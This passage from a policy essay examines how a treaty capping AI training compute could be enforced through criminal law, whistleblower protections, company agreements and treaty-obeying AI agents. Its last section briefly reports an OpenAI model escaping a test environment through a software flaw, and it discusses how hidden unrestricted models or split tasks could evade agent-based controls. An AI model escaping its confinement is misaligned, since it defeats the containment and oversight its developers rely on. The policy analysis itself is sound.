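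Cases in between would be harder. A government that wants its companies to lead the world could allow violations without ordering them, by not looking closely. Its officials may also know a good deal about what the companies are doing. In September 2026 President Trump published an accord on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Such close contact could help an honest government enforce a limit, but it could also give defendants an excuse, because American courts do not normally convict people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful.

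Prosecutors would also have to choose whom to charge. An agreement could make everyone who knowingly works on a forbidden run guilty, as chemical weapons laws do, or only the people with the power to approve it. The second approach has an American precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975), where the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation. He paid only a small fine, though, and a court would surely want proof of knowledge before sending anyone to prison.

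Charging only executives would make reporting easier, because engineers would be witnesses instead of accomplices and could come forward without confessing to a crime. But a determined executive would still find people to do the work, since staff would not risk prosecution. A reasonable compromise would be to make staff liable too, and exempt anyone who reports the run before investigators learn of it.

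### Reporting to a foreign body

Informants need to be exempt from secrecy and trade secret laws when they report. Most current protections cover only domestic reports. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, and Grassley's bill covers disclosures to American officials. Neither covers reports to an international agency or another government.

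American trade secrets law makes the same distinction. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Someone who goes to an agency in Geneva instead does not clearly qualify. The ordinary theft offence requires an intention to benefit somebody economically, which a report about a training run would rarely involve. But a person who discloses a secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government can be guilty of economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the international body would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing, so a prosecutor could argue that the informant knew who would benefit. The informant's employer could also sue for damages.

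European law is more generous. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive exempts people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest, and it does not limit whom they may tell.

Congress could close the American gap with a simple amendment adding the treaty's agency to the list of officials who may lawfully receive a report. Persuading Congress to pass it would be harder, because American legislators tend to think of foreigners as the people who steal AI secrets. Grassley's bill, for example, protects staff who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. Congress might more readily accept a domestic office that receives reports and must forward them to the agency. Such an office would work well if a company was cheating but badly if the government was. If the government had classified the project, the agreement would also have to override secrecy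 law.

### How many people know

A well-protected reporting channel still needs people who know of violations. The website of If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the vast computing budget a leading model needs. MIRI sees this as good news because a government can keep track of 150 people, but so small a group could also mean few potential informants.

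If 150 people knew about a forbidden run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 78 per cent. With 15 people it would be about 14 per cent, and each would have to be almost ten times as likely to report the run to bring the chance back to 78 per cent.

Luan's figure is only a rough guide to how many people would know, because he was counting people worldwide who could lead such work. A large run also needs people who buy chips, maintain the data center, pay the electricity bill and guard the network. Most of them would know that a big job was running, but perhaps not that it broke a rule. People also don't decide independently whether to report. A company that chose its staff for loyalty, or persuaded them that a rival was about to win, might have 150 people who would all stay silent.

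AI staff have been unusually willing to criticize their industry. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's risks. In July 2026, employees of AI companies petitioned the American government to help slow the industry down, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). Signing a petition is very different from revealing a secret project, but no comparable group of weapons scientists protested openly while Iraq or the Soviet Union was making biological weapons.

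Automation weakens rules that bind employees directly, because a forbidden project needs fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. The SAFE AI Act would let its regulator require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. Hashim and colleagues value this power because it could in effect ban fully automated research. Treaty drafters should also take seriously that such a rule would keep people involved who could witness violations.

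### One run over the limit

Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Congress has made it a crime to knowingly exceed the limit. A company in California uses 4,000 H100 chips to train a model for 12 days. At the rate assumed above, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day. The run crosses the limit on the eighth day and ends at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

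The engineer who planned the schedule knew before she started how much computing it would use, so prosecutors could charge her with an attempt even if somebody stopped the run on the third day. The company has recorded the job as two six-day runs, each legal because it used only about 8.3 × 10²³ operations. But the second run started from the model the first one produced. If the statute counts all the computing that went into a model, as the EU's AI Act does, she is guilty because the two count as one run.

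Her colleague, who maintains the chips, notices on the ninth day that the second job has loaded the first job's model. He adds the two jobs together and decides to tell someone. SB 53 does not protect him, because assessing risk is not his job. California's general employment law does protect him if he tells a government agency, because the criminal statute makes the run illegal. Without that statute, he could have reported only a danger, and most American laws would not have protected him. A criminalization clause would therefore protect informants, perhaps more than its drafters intend, because ordinary protections for reporting crime would apply at once.

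These protections have limits. If the colleague writes to the treaty's agency abroad, he faces the trade secrets problem again. He also kept the chips running on the ninth day after he understood what they were doing, so a hostile prosecutor could call him an accomplice. The statute would need to exempt him.

His largest loss might be his shares in the company, a loss few legislatures have thought about. AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares, and a dismissed employee may lose those he has not yet earned outright. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A court can order a company to pay the colleague's lost salary, but working out what his shares would have been worth is much harder. An agreement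 could avoid that problem by forbidding companies to cancel an employee's shares because he made a report.

### What companies could promise each other

AI companies could sign a pact to limit training without waiting for a treaty, but only a state can make breaking it a crime. Even if every large developer signed, an engineer who broke the pact would risk her job and perhaps a lawsuit, but the pact itself could not make her a criminal.

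If AI companies agreed to blacklist engineers who had trained oversized models, their executives could face criminal charges under American antitrust law. The law forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement, with prison terms of up to ten years, and prosecutors have brought criminal cases over companies' promises not to hire each other's staff. An agreement to limit training might also count as a restriction on output, unless the government required or approved it. Promises to protect informants carry much less risk because they do not reduce competition.

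Companies can lift many confidentiality restrictions themselves because they own most of the secrets in question. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from reporting to the federal government. Each company can waive those terms. It can also authorize staff to give its trade secrets to a named recipient, and a disclosure the owner has authorized is not theft. In the United States, a treaty can achieve the same result only through Congress. But a company cannot waive confidentiality for secrets that belong to its customers, its suppliers or the government.

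Some AI companies have made it easier for staff to raise concerns. After the Kokotajlo affair, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce its non-disparagement terms, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, let staff report breaches anonymously. Anthropic also committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These are improvements, but each company can rewrite its own policy.

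The 2024 letter comes closest to a draft of a common standard. Its signers asked companies to drop any ban on criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. An agreement between companies could adopt these demands almost unchanged.

The promises would be worth little unless staff could enforce them. The simplest method is to write them into employment contracts. Alternatively, the companies could name their employees as beneficiaries of the agreement, since English and American courts can let people enforce a contract made for their benefit even if they are not parties to it. In 1928, the Danzig railway officials won a similar right under an agreement between governments.

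The usefulness of such rights would depend on their details. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and she disputes the reason it gave. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The companies could adopt the EU directive's presumption of retaliation and let staff take such disputes to court instead of private arbitration.

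The companies could also share a verifier, an independent body that took reports from the staff of every signatory. It would check each report in confidence and tell the other signatories only whether a breach had occurred, without revealing the method behind the model. Rivals would have a strong reason to pay for this, because each wants to know that the others are complying. An outside auditor of the kind the White House wants developers to hire could do this if the companies agreed to use the same one. The Paris Call's signatories have already accepted the principle of independent evaluation.

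The agreement's weak point would be its membership. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord, and Chinese companies signed neither. A company could also leave the agreement when it most wanted to cheat. Its staff would keep any rights written into their own contracts, which is the best reason for putting them there.

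### Free speech and the freedom to do research

Opponents of a criminal limit would argue that it punishes inquiry. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech. On this view, training a model is an experiment expressed in code, and a government should not be able to jail a researcher for it.

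The usual reply to the free-speech objection is that the law already regulates experiments. Researchers need permission to keep dangerous pathogens or to test drugs on people, although they are free to discuss the ideas behind the work. American courts generally allow a rule aimed at conduct to burden speech somewhat if it serves an important interest and goes no further than it needs to. A ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computing fits that description fairly well, because anyone could still publish a paper, write code or argue that superintelligence would be good for the world. MIRI's drafts would also permit a ban on publishing methods, which does not fit it because the ban is aimed at speech.

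This reply depends largely on where the limit is. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take a single H100 nearly 700,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million, more than most university groups can afford. A run of 10²¹ operations costs about $1,400, and a doctoral student could exceed it by accident. As training methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit to keep it effective, and each reduction would expose more ordinary researchers to prosecution. The objection is therefore weak against a limit of 10²⁴ but gets stronger as the limit falls. A government could postpone the problem by licensing small academic runs and reserving prison for those who train without a licence, but it would then be deciding which academics may experiment.

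A legal duty to report colleagues would raise a further objection, because it would force people to speak. Joseph Rotblat wanted such a duty, but none of the AI laws described here imposes one on staff. Making voluntary reporting a defence, with no penalty for silence, would avoid most of this problem.

Protecting whistleblowers directly serves free speech. The First Amendment restrains the American government but not private employers, so it did not protect Kokotajlo from OpenAI's contract. The signers of the 2024 letter complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Someone who values open debate about AI could therefore consistently oppose criminal limits on research and want the strongest possible protection for whistleblowers.

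### Binding the AI agents instead

If AI systems do most of the work, an agreement could try to bind them as well as their human colleagues. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that generally carry out their instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Such agents would not need the threat of prison or the offer of asylum, as human employees might. An agent managing the 12-day run, for example, would add up the operations and refuse to continue past the limit, even if its operators told it to.

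The article presents AI agents built to obey a treaty as a way for governments to trust each other. An agreement on AI would normally require intrusive checks on how each state uses its systems, which could expose military secrets. If other states could confirm that an agent was built to obey the treaty, they would have less need to watch everything it did. The article argues that international law should attribute the agents' actions to the states that deploy them, without making the agents legal persons. It suggests that the agents interpret a treaty by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention or by special rules written into the treaty.

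It covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which now do most AI development. Extending it to companies would require national laws that make them use such agents and inspectors who can check that they do.

Inspection would also remain a problem. A government that wanted to cheat could use the approved agents for its public work and a model without the restriction for a secret run. Inspectors would have to show that no such model existed, which is much like finding an undeclared warhead. Even an honest government could not be sure that its agents would behave as designed. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems had been confined to a test environment and got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

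Dividing the work would keep agents from recognizing that it was prohibited, just as it does with staff. If a hundred agents each handled one part of a run and none saw the total, none would have a reason to refuse. The article's definition also does not include reporting, so an agent designed only to refuse would not tell the agency what it had been asked to do. States could add a duty to report, but few would accept an agent in their own ministries that reported them to a foreign body, for the same reasons they have never accepted such a duty for their scientists.
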